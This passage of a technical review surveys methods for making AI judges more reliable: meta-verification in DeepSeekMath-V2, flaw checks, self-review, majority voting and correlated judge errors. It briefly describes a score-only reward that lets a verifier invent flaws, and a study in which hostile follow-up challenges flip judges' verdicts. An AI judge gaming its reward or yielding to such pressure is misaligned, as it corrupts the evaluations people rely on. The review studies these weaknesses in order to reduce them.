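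The reviewers were assessing their own method on at most 20 proofs per judge, but the contrast between Qwen and the others is too large to dismiss. A flaw check could remove most of Qwen's false rejections. For GPT-5, the main need is to keep minor errors from failing a proof. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms about answers to questions on source documents, and 22 were real errors that the labels didn't cover. When a flaw check is scored against labels like these, deleting a real flaw can count as correct.

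### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to check the analysis

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes mathematical proofs and grades them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained its verifier and a second model that checks the verifier's work. They call this check meta-verification.

The verifier sees a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It summarises the issues it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. For training, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. The reward was

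*F* × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where *F* is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, s′ is the verifier's score and s is the experts'.

This formula rewards only the score. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if every flaw on its list is invented. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the analyses as well. An analysis got 0 if all its reported flaws were unfounded. It got 0.5 if only some were, or if it described the proof inaccurately or gave a score that didn't fit the flaws. Otherwise it got 1. The second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and its rating *M* became another factor in the verifier's reward:

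*F* × (1 − |s′ − s|) × *M*

A verifier that gives the right score but lists one real flaw and one invented flaw now earns 0.5 instead of 1. The researchers trained the final verifier on both tasks, so a single model can list flaws and check them.

Meta-verification apparently improved the verifier's analyses, whose average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This improvement is uncertain, because the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from that model. The paper gives no expert ratings of the new analyses.

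The check also looks only for falsely reported flaws. Its prompt instructs the model to approve an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. In training, the score term discourages missed errors, since giving 1 to a worthless proof earns no reward. Anyone using the prompt alone would lack this safeguard. The equivalent prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) covers both missed and falsely reported errors.

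As the model's proofs improved, experts needed longer to find the errors in them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that uses repeated verification:

1. The verifier analyses a new proof *n* times.
2. Each analysis that reports flaws goes through *m* meta-verifications, and counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

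Running more analyses makes it more likely that one will catch a subtle flaw, and the confirmation step keeps the extra analyses from adding false flaws. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't quantify the agreement or give values for *n*, *m* and *k*.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proof search could stop early only if a candidate passed all 64 of its verifications. If each verification independently had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, a perfect proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time, so a rule this strict needs a verifier that rarely does this. But the paper doesn't test a version without meta-verification, so we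 can't tell from these results how much meta-verification contributed.

*CAPE* (2025) uses the same reward and checks the listed flaws one at a time. It reports that the rate of invented flaws fell from 19% to 4%, which is close to the four-fifths reduction in the example above.

### Reviewing a bug report without extra training

A few months before DeepSeek's work, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) described a flaw check built from prompts alone. One model plays every role. It writes a solution, improves it, then checks it step by step and produces a bug report. For each problem, it quotes the faulty passage and classifies the problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on the faulty step but still checks the independent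 parts. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues. Both rules help stop one flaw from producing a string of entries.

An optional review then deletes entries that aren't real problems. The solver revises the solution based on the remaining entries. If it disagrees with an entry, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The cycle repeats, and the pipeline accepts a solution only after it has passed verification five times.

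With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best. But Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's accuracy or run the pipeline without the review. They thought the verifier seldom missed a critical error but sometimes reported gaps too trivial for a mathematician to care about.

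A false alarm also does less harm here than in judging. The solver has to rewrite the proof, which may even make it clearer, whereas a judge can't change the response and has to mark it down. Such loops don't always work so well, though. Huang, Tang and colleagues built a similar one around the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Their own graders gave its IMO solutions 17 points out of 42 with twelve whole-proof checks per round, and 22 with the method that zooms in on smaller parts. Without any checking, the model got 13 points, using about a tenth of the tokens that the twelve checks used.

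Requiring every check to pass is also risky because a check that fails to run can be mistaken for a rejection. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) required three models to approve any proof of an open problem in coding theory, and its software recorded a crash or an unreadable reply as a rejection. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in one of these ways in 10 of 12 reviews, so the system couldn't have accepted even a correct proof. The records of these failures looked just like ordinary rejections, so a check that fails to run should be recorded as missing.

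### Keeping an error only if fixing it helps

In translation, a judge can test whether a flaw is real by trying to fix it. *MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts with an error list from the GEMBA-MQM prompt. For each error, the same model edits the translation to correct it, then compares the edited version with the original translation in both orders. If the edit isn't an improvement, the error comes off the list. The score is the sum of the usual fixed deductions for the remaining errors, with a minimum of −25.

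The researchers tested eight open models on 106,758 translated segments from 54 systems. The table shows results for four of the models before and after filtering. Precision is the share of the text a model marked as wrong that human experts had also marked.

| Judge | System pairs ordered correctly | Accuracy on segments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.4% → 83.2% | 49.5% → 51.0% | 9.0% → 10.4% |
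| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.8% → 85.8% | 52.5% → 53.1% | 10.5% → 10.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.2% → 88.3% | 53.1% → 54.2% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Tower 13B | 83.6% → 85.0% | 52.1% → 52.3% | 21.2% → 21.4% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. They were larger for translations from English into four Indian languages, where segment-level accuracy rose by 0.5 to 14.4 points. Deleting errors at random made the scores worse, so shorter lists alone don't explain the benefit. But filtering more than triples the text that the model generates, from about 47 to 156 tokens per segment, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether averaging the error lists from three ordinary runs would have helped as much.

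The precision column shows that even after the check, human experts still hadn't marked about 80 to 90% of the text that these judges called wrong. One reason may be that each model rated its own edits too highly. When a model rated its edit as the better version, a separate quality metric agreed only 57 to 80% of the time. The test can also fail in principle. An edit can improve a translation by fixing something other than the listed error, which then stays on the list even if it isn't real. A model may also discard a real error because it can't fix it. This second problem would be worse for mathematical proofs, where a fatal gap may have no fix at all.

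Later methods also require a concrete consequence, but not a repair. Under the protocol in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a criticism counts only if it comes with evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction.

### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | Good at removing | Likely to leave in |
|---|---|---|
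| Same model, fresh context | Careless or exaggerated entries | Misunderstandings that the model repeats |
| Different model | Some of those misunderstandings | Mistakes that both models make |
| Quotation must match the text | References to things that aren't there | False claims about genuine passages |
| Tool or test run | Anything the test can settle | Flaws that no test covers |

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used several of these checks in sequence to find bugs in the grading programs of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. One language-model agent read about 43,000 lines of code from 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects. The first check was whether the cited file and line existed and contained the code described, and 715 reports passed.

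A second agent then saw only the report and the code, and tried to refute the report. Any doubt counted as a refutation, and only 158 reports survived. In 83% of the rejections, the second agent decided that the reported behavior was intended or that the report exaggerated the severity. In just 4%, it found that the first agent had misread the code or made up numbers.

Finally, the researchers turned 70 reports into test cases and ran them. Thirty-one tests were inconclusive because even the reference solution didn't get full marks, and one failed to run. The other 38 confirmed 36 reports and refuted 2, so the refuter had evidently left few false ones. Nobody tested the reports it had rejected, so the number of real defects it threw away is unknown and, given its instructions, may be large.

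Quotation matching removed only 8 of the 723 reports, but it takes almost no compute. It would not have caught the false entry in the Minecraft example, since the story does call the king quiet. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which evaluates judges of mathematical proofs, goes further and requires the proof's text to support the objection.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for the fresh-context check. Its method rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, checks each one in a separate call, and uses a final call to decide which of the reported errors are real. On 200 competition proofs, this method and an ordinary judge, both using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Removing the final call made the results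 worse, so the improvement did not come from the modules alone.

A different model can also catch flaws that the first one misses. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 rejected three attempts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had approved, each claiming to settle the open problem. No expert reviewed those three, and Gemini might also have rejected them if asked a second time.

Tools give the most reliable answers, but only to narrow questions. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) tests whether the functions a program uses exist. It raised no false alarms, while a language-model judge wrongly flagged 8 valid uses in one set of programs and 10 in another. The tool missed some errors, such as an invented function that had the same name as a real one but took different arguments. Tool reports can also be wrong, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) has models check reports from code-analysis tools against the code.

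### Critiques that are true but useless

Even when every flaw a judge lists is real, some may not matter, and the list may omit one that does. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found both problems using the JETTS benchmark. In one of its tests, a judge criticises a response, the model that wrote it revises it up to nine times, and the judge picks the best version. They compared the result with two options that take less compute: the model's single most probable response, and the judge's pick from ten responses written without criticism.

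This test covered six judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and instruction following. On average, none beat both of the options that need less compute. The final choice was most often the original version, at least for the model that revised the most.

Zhou and colleagues then read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges gave high scores to responses with real mistakes because the responses were easy to follow, so nothing prompted the writer to fix the mistakes. Others criticized minor style issues in fully correct responses, and the revisions sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. These judges are small and old, and later models probably write better critiques. But checking the listed flaws couldn't have solved the first problem, because the decisive flaw wasn't on the list. The style criticisms might pass a check that tests only whether a flaw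 exists, so the check also has to test whether the flaw justifies the verdict, as DeepSeek's does.

### What checks the checker

A flaw check is one more fallible judgment, and someone could add a check of the check, and so on. *Odds Law* (2026) has a formula for verifiers that also shows how much each layer on a flaw list can add. If a check keeps a share β of the real flaws and a share α of the false ones, then

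odds that a kept flaw is real = odds before the check × β/α

Suppose half the listed flaws are real, and each check keeps 85% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, as in the earlier example. Each check then multiplies the odds that a remaining flaw is real by 4.25.

| Checks | Listed flaws that are real | Real flaws still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 81% | 85% |
| 2 | 95% | 72% |
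| 3 | 99% | 61% |

The third check raises the share of listed flaws that are real by only four percentage points, and it discards another 11% of the real flaws on the original list. Even this gain is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the checks err independently, and repeated calls to one model often don't. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma can pass unnoticed if the model that proposes it and the model that checks it make the same error.

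Shao and colleagues partly address the regress by arguing that confirming a named flaw is easier than finding one. Each layer therefore has a simpler task than the layer below. This doesn't establish that the top layer is right, though. Their chain ends with experts who rated the analyses. The chain in *Veritas* ends with tests, plus two trials in which the first agent reported nothing on a correct program and found the planted defect in a faulty one. Two trials are very few, but planting flaws in some responses and leaving others clean is an easy way to estimate α and β for any check.

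Once those rates are known, the choice is a trade-off between three quantities from *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026): wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, and how often the more demanding check has to run. A judge can run that check less often, without affecting the other two quantities, by checking only the listed flaws that could change the verdict. Under a rule that fails a response for any critical flaw, it can stop as soon as it has confirmed one. In the apartment example, once the judge confirms that the 30-day wait is missing, it doesn't need to check whether the letter was too vague.

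## Asking the judge to reconsider its own verdict

A judge can draw the wrong conclusion from its list of flaws even if every flaw is real. In a second-level review, a model reads the first verdict and its reasoning, then either confirms the verdict or replaces it. This step is easy to add to an existing judge because the same model can do it with one more prompt, and it needs no reference answer, marking scheme or tool.

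*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) uses a typical version. The reviewing call receives the judge's whole task, including the question and the response, and everything the judge wrote. It answers "correct" if it finds no errors and agrees with the verdict. Otherwise it answers "not_correct" and supplies a new explanation and verdict. In the Minecraft example, the reviewing call would receive a score of 4 out of 5 and a comment that the summary is clear. It would still have to detect, without being told, that the summary never mentions a video game.

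### Why a second look might help or hurt

The main argument for the design is that checking can be easier than judging. The first call has to search the whole response for anything that matters, while the reviewer can start from a written argument and look for a step that doesn't follow. Some verdicts contradict the reasoning behind them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim and then rule on it, using claims where the correct ruling was that the evidence conflicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side on 27 of these claims, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, this happened in 23 of 33 one-sided rulings. A reviewer could catch such errors just by comparing the list with the ruling.

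One argument against the design is that a review adds no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using information theory. The first answer was derived from the input, so it can't reduce the uncertainty about the right answer any further than the input already does. This holds for a perfect reasoner, which would extract everything from the input the first time. A real judge misses things, so it may notice something new when it reads the response again, but it may also miss something it caught the first time.

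The reviewer may also anchor on the first verdict, because it reads a fluent defence of that verdict before forming its own view. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models judging other models' judgments share those models' biases, and mostly check whether a judgment is internally consistent rather than true.

The opposite danger is suggestion, where a request to reconsider can imply that something is wrong and the model may then give up a correct verdict. This is worse than anchoring, which makes the review useless but not harmful. Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on the prompt's wording.

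### A review of 534 verdicts

Biskupski and Kleber tested second-level review on 534 items from eight small datasets. For most items, the judge had to decide whether a model's answer contained something undesirable, such as instructions for a crime or another person's private data. Each of the six judge models gave first verdicts using three different prompts, then reviewed its own verdicts.

Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one) and is 1 for a perfect judge. The review lowered F1 for nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and the exceptions gained very little. The average loss was 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most. Qwen also produced more unreadable outputs when it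 had to review.

A loss of 0.01 is roughly five of the 534 verdicts, too few to show that the review hurt any one of the stronger models. The consistent direction is more convincing, although the 18 combinations aren't independent tests because they share the same items and labels. The labels are also a weak point because one person wrote them all. When Biskupski and Kleber read GPT-4o's explanations, the few they found inadequate came from a different reading of the task. Some of the verdicts the review "spoiled" may therefore have been defensible.

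There was also little to correct, since GPT-4o with its best prompt had an F1 of 0.96 before any review. If its accuracy was about the same, a reviewer would have to be 24 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one just to keep accuracy the same. These models are now several generations old, and a harder task might leave more errors to correct. But the result gives no reason to expect that a plain "check this judgment" prompt will improve a judge that already works well.

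### Challenging a verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested how easily follow-up messages change a judge's verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general instructions. Some follow-ups then repeated the question or neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. Others challenged the verdict by expressing doubt, reporting that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer a particular answer.

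| Follow-up | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same question again | 1.0% |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| Challenge in favour of the answer the judge rejected | 49% |
| The same, citing experts | 74% |
| Challenge in favour of an answer chosen independently of the verdict | 19.4% |
| The same, citing experts | 31.7% |

The neutral request to reconsider changed none of the 200 verdicts, even though about a third of those for which Dutta and Moharir had human labels disagreed with the labels.

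The first kind of challenge always favours the answer the judge rejected, so a judge that goes along with it must change its verdict. This shows how easily a challenge can overturn a verdict. The second kind favours the judge's own choice about half the time, and in those cases a judge that goes along with it keeps its verdict. This version can show whether a challenge steers the judge towards a particular answer.

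It found no steering towards the answer the challenge favoured. Verdicts matched that answer 49.4% of the time after the challenge, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. If the neutral request again changed almost nothing, about 8.8% of the challenges moved the judge towards the favoured answer and 10.6% away from it. The judges apparently reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge recommended.

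These figures also show that the choice of target can't fully explain the gap between 49% and 19.4%, so something else must have differed too, perhaps the wording of the challenges. If the target were the only difference, about 24% of the verdicts would have changed, all towards the favoured answer. The 49% is therefore best read as the result of one deliberately hostile test, not as a general rate at which judges give in.

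Some changes of verdict are corrections, so the break-even rule is needed to tell whether the challenges did harm. In the hostile test, 68% of the first verdicts matched the human labels. The challenges corrected 54% of the wrong verdicts and spoiled 45% of the right ones:

change in accuracy = 0.32 × 0.54 − 0.68 × 0.45 ≈ −0.13

Accuracy therefore fell by about 13 percentage points. The judges corrected 54% of their errors, so to break even they could have spoiled at most 25% of their right verdicts. They were only 1.2 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, and they needed to be 2.1 times as likely. In the other test, agreement with people fell by only 3.3 points when the challenge cited experts, and didn't fall at all for the other two types of challenge.

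Neither the judges' confidence nor their explanations indicated which changes to trust. The judges always reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100, even for verdicts they then reversed. When they reversed a verdict, they usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one, instead of pointing to a mistake in their earlier reasoning. In the hostile test, they changed 75% of their verdicts on pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% on the other pairs.

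A multi-step procedure can unintentionally have much the same effect as telling a judge that experts disagree with it. The challenge may come from a flaw list that contradicts the first verdict, a second judge's dissent, or a complaint from the model that wrote the response. If the prompt presents any of these as authoritative, the judge may change its verdict whether or not the challenge is right. Both of Dutta and Moharir's judges belong to the GPT-4o family, so newer models may be less likely to do this.

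### What research on self-correction found

Researchers had seen the same problem in models that revise their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again using the review, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions often looked plausible, and the review prompt made the model more likely to pick another option.

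Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer was never changed to a wrong one. Another gain came from a first prompt that didn't state the full requirements. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single response scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

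Some questions in such tests look a lot like judging. BoolQ, for example, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. In Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a second pass lowered accuracy on BoolQ for 20 of 28 openly available models, but on school mathematics for only 10.

Tao and colleagues had five models read 908 film reviews and estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. The models then saw each estimate again and could change it. The mean squared error rose for every model, by between 5% for Mistral Large and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On multiple-choice mathematics, a second pass made almost no difference for the models. Human raters did the same tasks and improved on both. They started out worse than the models on the film reviews, but their average error fell by 18%. The three best raters started level with the best model and improved by 25%. People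 changed their answers less often than the models did, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

The models' second estimates may have drifted towards the ratings they give by default, which would be consistent with the data. Such drift would replace a distinctive, correct score with a more typical one. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

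### When a second pass does help

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much better results on problems whose answers are easy to check. Their clearest case is SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Finding an assignment that works can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The table shows some of their results, with flips converted to percentages of the first answers that were wrong or right. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is an exam of expert-level questions.

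| Task and model | First accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| BBEH, open questions, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| HLE, multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

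The SAT results contradict the claim that a second pass can never help without new information. The models had all the information they needed from the start, and the second pass let them use it. However, Stav and colleagues compared self-correction only with a single answer, so some of the gains may come from extra computation. Huang and colleagues had argued in 2023 that self-correction should be compared with methods that use the same number of model calls.

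Gains on very hard tests can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 6.5 points, because it had so few right answers to lose. Zhang's results include the reverse case. Llama 3.1 70B started with 89% of its BoolQ answers right, and the second pass changed only 5% of those to wrong answers while correcting 35% of the wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Most judges that anyone would consider using are right far more often than they are wrong, so their situation is much more like Llama's than DeepSeek's.

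In BBEH, a second pass helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify. If this also holds for judging, reconsideration should work best for verdicts that depend on checkable facts, such as whether a response has exactly five steps or whether a quotation appears in the source. It should work worst for overall impressions of quality, which are the verdicts people most want to improve.

### What reasoning models change

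The older studies mostly used models that answered with little or no deliberation. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often notice and fix mistakes as they go. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models, even those without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors before finishing the same answer. So the claim in Huang and colleagues' title is no longer true in general, and may never have been.

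A separate review hasn't necessarily become more useful. If the model has already checked its work within the first call, the errors that remain are the ones it failed to notice. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that another study from that year found that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because their errors are deeper. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern in the table above, correcting only 9% of its wrong answers on open BBEH questions. In ProofBench, asking the reasoning model o3 to criticise its own evaluation of a proof barely changed its accuracy.

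Reconsidering also seems to do less harm when the judge is a reasoning model. Gemini 3 Pro changed almost no correct verdicts to wrong ones, and the small changes in o3's scores roughly cancelled out. With a strong reasoning model, a plain second-level review will therefore most likely cost more and leave the verdicts nearly unchanged.

### Two reviewers that gained from reflection

*The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a system that writes machine-learning papers, along with a reviewer based on GPT-4o that judges them. The reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses, gives scores and recommends acceptance or rejection. It then reflects on its review five times. On 500 papers submitted to the 2022 ICLR conference, reflection improved the accuracy of its decisions by about two percentage points, and the complete reviewer reached 70%.

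A gain of two percentage points on 500 papers means ten more correct decisions. By McNemar's test, that would be significant only if reflection changed no more than 20 decisions in total, for example 15 for the better and 5 for the worse. It's also unclear whether reflection made the reviewer better at telling good papers from bad, or just more likely to reject them. The conference had rejected most of the papers, so a reviewer can raise its accuracy just by rejecting more. This seems to have happened when the researchers added an example review to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 68% to 70%, but balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 60%, because the reviewer rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted, up from 67%.

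Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that combines five reviews into a final decision. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025. Human reviewers did about as well in an earlier experiment, at 66%. These figures are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much reflection contributes.

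The stronger positive result comes from code review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how many known defects an automated reviewer finds in 174 code changes. With Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises its own output and tries again, GPT-5.2 found 33.0% of the defects, up from 28.9% without it. Gemma 4 31B rose from 14.0% to 21.6%, and gpt-oss-20b from 7.1% to 13.4%. The improvement held no matter which of three models decided whether a comment matched a known defect.

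In this case the second pass adds to a list of findings, whereas a second-level review replaces a verdict. Another search can find defects the first one missed without losing any already found. A fair comparison would be with the merged findings of two independent reviews, since those would also find more than one review does. Still, the result suggests that asking the judge what the first review missed may be more productive than asking whether the first verdict was right.

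### Rules for allowing a change

Anyone who wants a judge to reconsider can limit the damage in several ways, though most of them have little testing behind them.

Neutral wording for the second pass has the most support. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and varied only the instruction for the second pass. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and the neutral one told it to double-check and change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch spoiled many more answers than they corrected. Dutta and Moharir's results are consistent with this. However, neutral wording seems to do less harm mostly because the model changes fewer answers, so these findings support avoiding loaded prompts but don't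 justify adding a review.

A stricter rule lets the model change its answer only if it names an error. Zhang used such a rule for arithmetic, where the model had to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. OLMo 3 7B kept all 1,301 of its readable answers, although about 60% of them were wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.5% to 43.0%. Zhang didn't run the same models without the rule, so we can't tell whether it helped. Dutta and Moharir propose the rule for judges, but only as future work.

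Requiring the judge to name an error before it changes a verdict offers little protection if the judge can make one up, and the judges in the experiment readily wrote new justifications for reversed verdicts. The rule would probably work better if a separate flaw check, run in another call, had to confirm the error before the verdict changed. In the Minecraft example, this check should stop a reviewer from lowering the score for the word "active" but still allow a lower score for the missing video game.

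A third option is to hide the first verdict. The second call gets the response and any confirmed flaws in a fresh context, without the earlier score or the argument for it, so the judge can't anchor on the first verdict, defend it or abandon it. *Cherry-pick Override* used a fresh context to ask judges whether the evidence for a claim was two-sided, and they often recognised a conflict that their original ruling had ignored. But a fresh context also loses earlier reasoning that can improve the judge's ratings. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. One judge's quality ratings separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when the same prompt first asked whether following the explanation would get the request allowed, and 0.89 when the prompt asked only about quality. Passing on the findings while hiding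 the score might keep most of the benefit, but none of these studies compares a hidden first verdict with a visible one.

Whatever the rule, it makes sense to store the verdicts from both before and after the review. This adds almost no overhead and lets the pipeline fall back on the first verdict when the review is unreadable. It also lets developers count corrective and harmful flips on a labelled sample, which they can't do from the F1 scores before and after the review.

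The counts may show that only changes in one direction are worth keeping. Suppose a lenient judge reviews its verdicts on 200 responses. It changes 12 passes to fails, 9 of them correctly, and 8 fails to passes, only 2 of them correctly. Accepting every change gains two correct verdicts (11 corrected, 9 spoiled), while accepting only the changes from pass to fail gains six. The developer should test such a rule on fresh responses, because with numbers this small the difference between the two directions could easily be luck.

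## Independent votes, discussion between judges, and extra steps only for hard cases

Each call used for a flaw list, a check or a review could instead produce another independent verdict. For o3 in ProofBench, averaging repeated single passes gave more accurate scores than the two-step design. A fixed number of calls can also be used for a discussion between judges, or for extra steps on only the responses that seem to need them.

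### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

If five judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. With nine judges, this rises to 95%. But if the judges always err on the same responses, the majority is right 75% of the time, however many vote.

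Repeated runs of one judge usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the responses and 15% of the time on the rest, which also averages 75%. Three votes raise its accuracy on the first group to 97% but lower it on the second to 6%, for a total of 79%. More votes can't raise the total beyond about 80%, because the judge's usual verdict on the second group is wrong.

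Yagubyan measured how many runs it takes to find a judge's usual verdict. In the 29-question test described earlier, both judges made each comparison 50 times, and Yagubyan checked how often a smaller number of runs produced the same winner as all 50. One run did so 86.6% of the time, three runs reached 90%, and eleven reached 95%. On the 14 questions with the steadiest verdicts, one run was enough for 90% and three for 95%. But on the other 15 questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. When a question is that close, the 50-run majority is itself partly luck, so the judge may not have a stable verdict.

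These figures describe stability, not accuracy. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. A different prompt or judge can therefore reverse the majority verdict of eleven runs.

When there are only two options, voting can also stop early. A developer can run three votes at once and add two more only if those three disagree. The verdict is always the same as with five votes, because two more votes can't overturn three that agree. For a judge that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, this reduces the average from 5 calls to about 3.5.

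### Different judges often make the same mistakes

Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents review design proposals for software such as Linux, uses GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges. Each model decides three times whether a review meets a criterion, and the final verdict is the median of the nine. All nine verdicts agreed on 86% of the 39,698 decisions, so a single call would have given the same result in most cases.

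Two people also labelled 852 of these decisions. On average, a single judgment agreed with a person 89.9% of the time, and the panel about 91%. The two people agreed with each other on 89.6% of the decisions. Where they disagreed, no verdict could match both, so the highest possible average was 94.8%. Using nine calls instead of one closed about a quarter of the gap between a single judgment and that maximum.

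Shared errors are a likely reason for such small gains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 people supplied the right answer for each of 1,000 items. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey sampling:

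effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the equivalent number of independent votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. The panel did better than the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the items, but the best judge alone reached 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, but someone who has them may do better with one good judge than with a panel.

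Using judges from different companies made little difference, because errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families as within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and many of the items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too.

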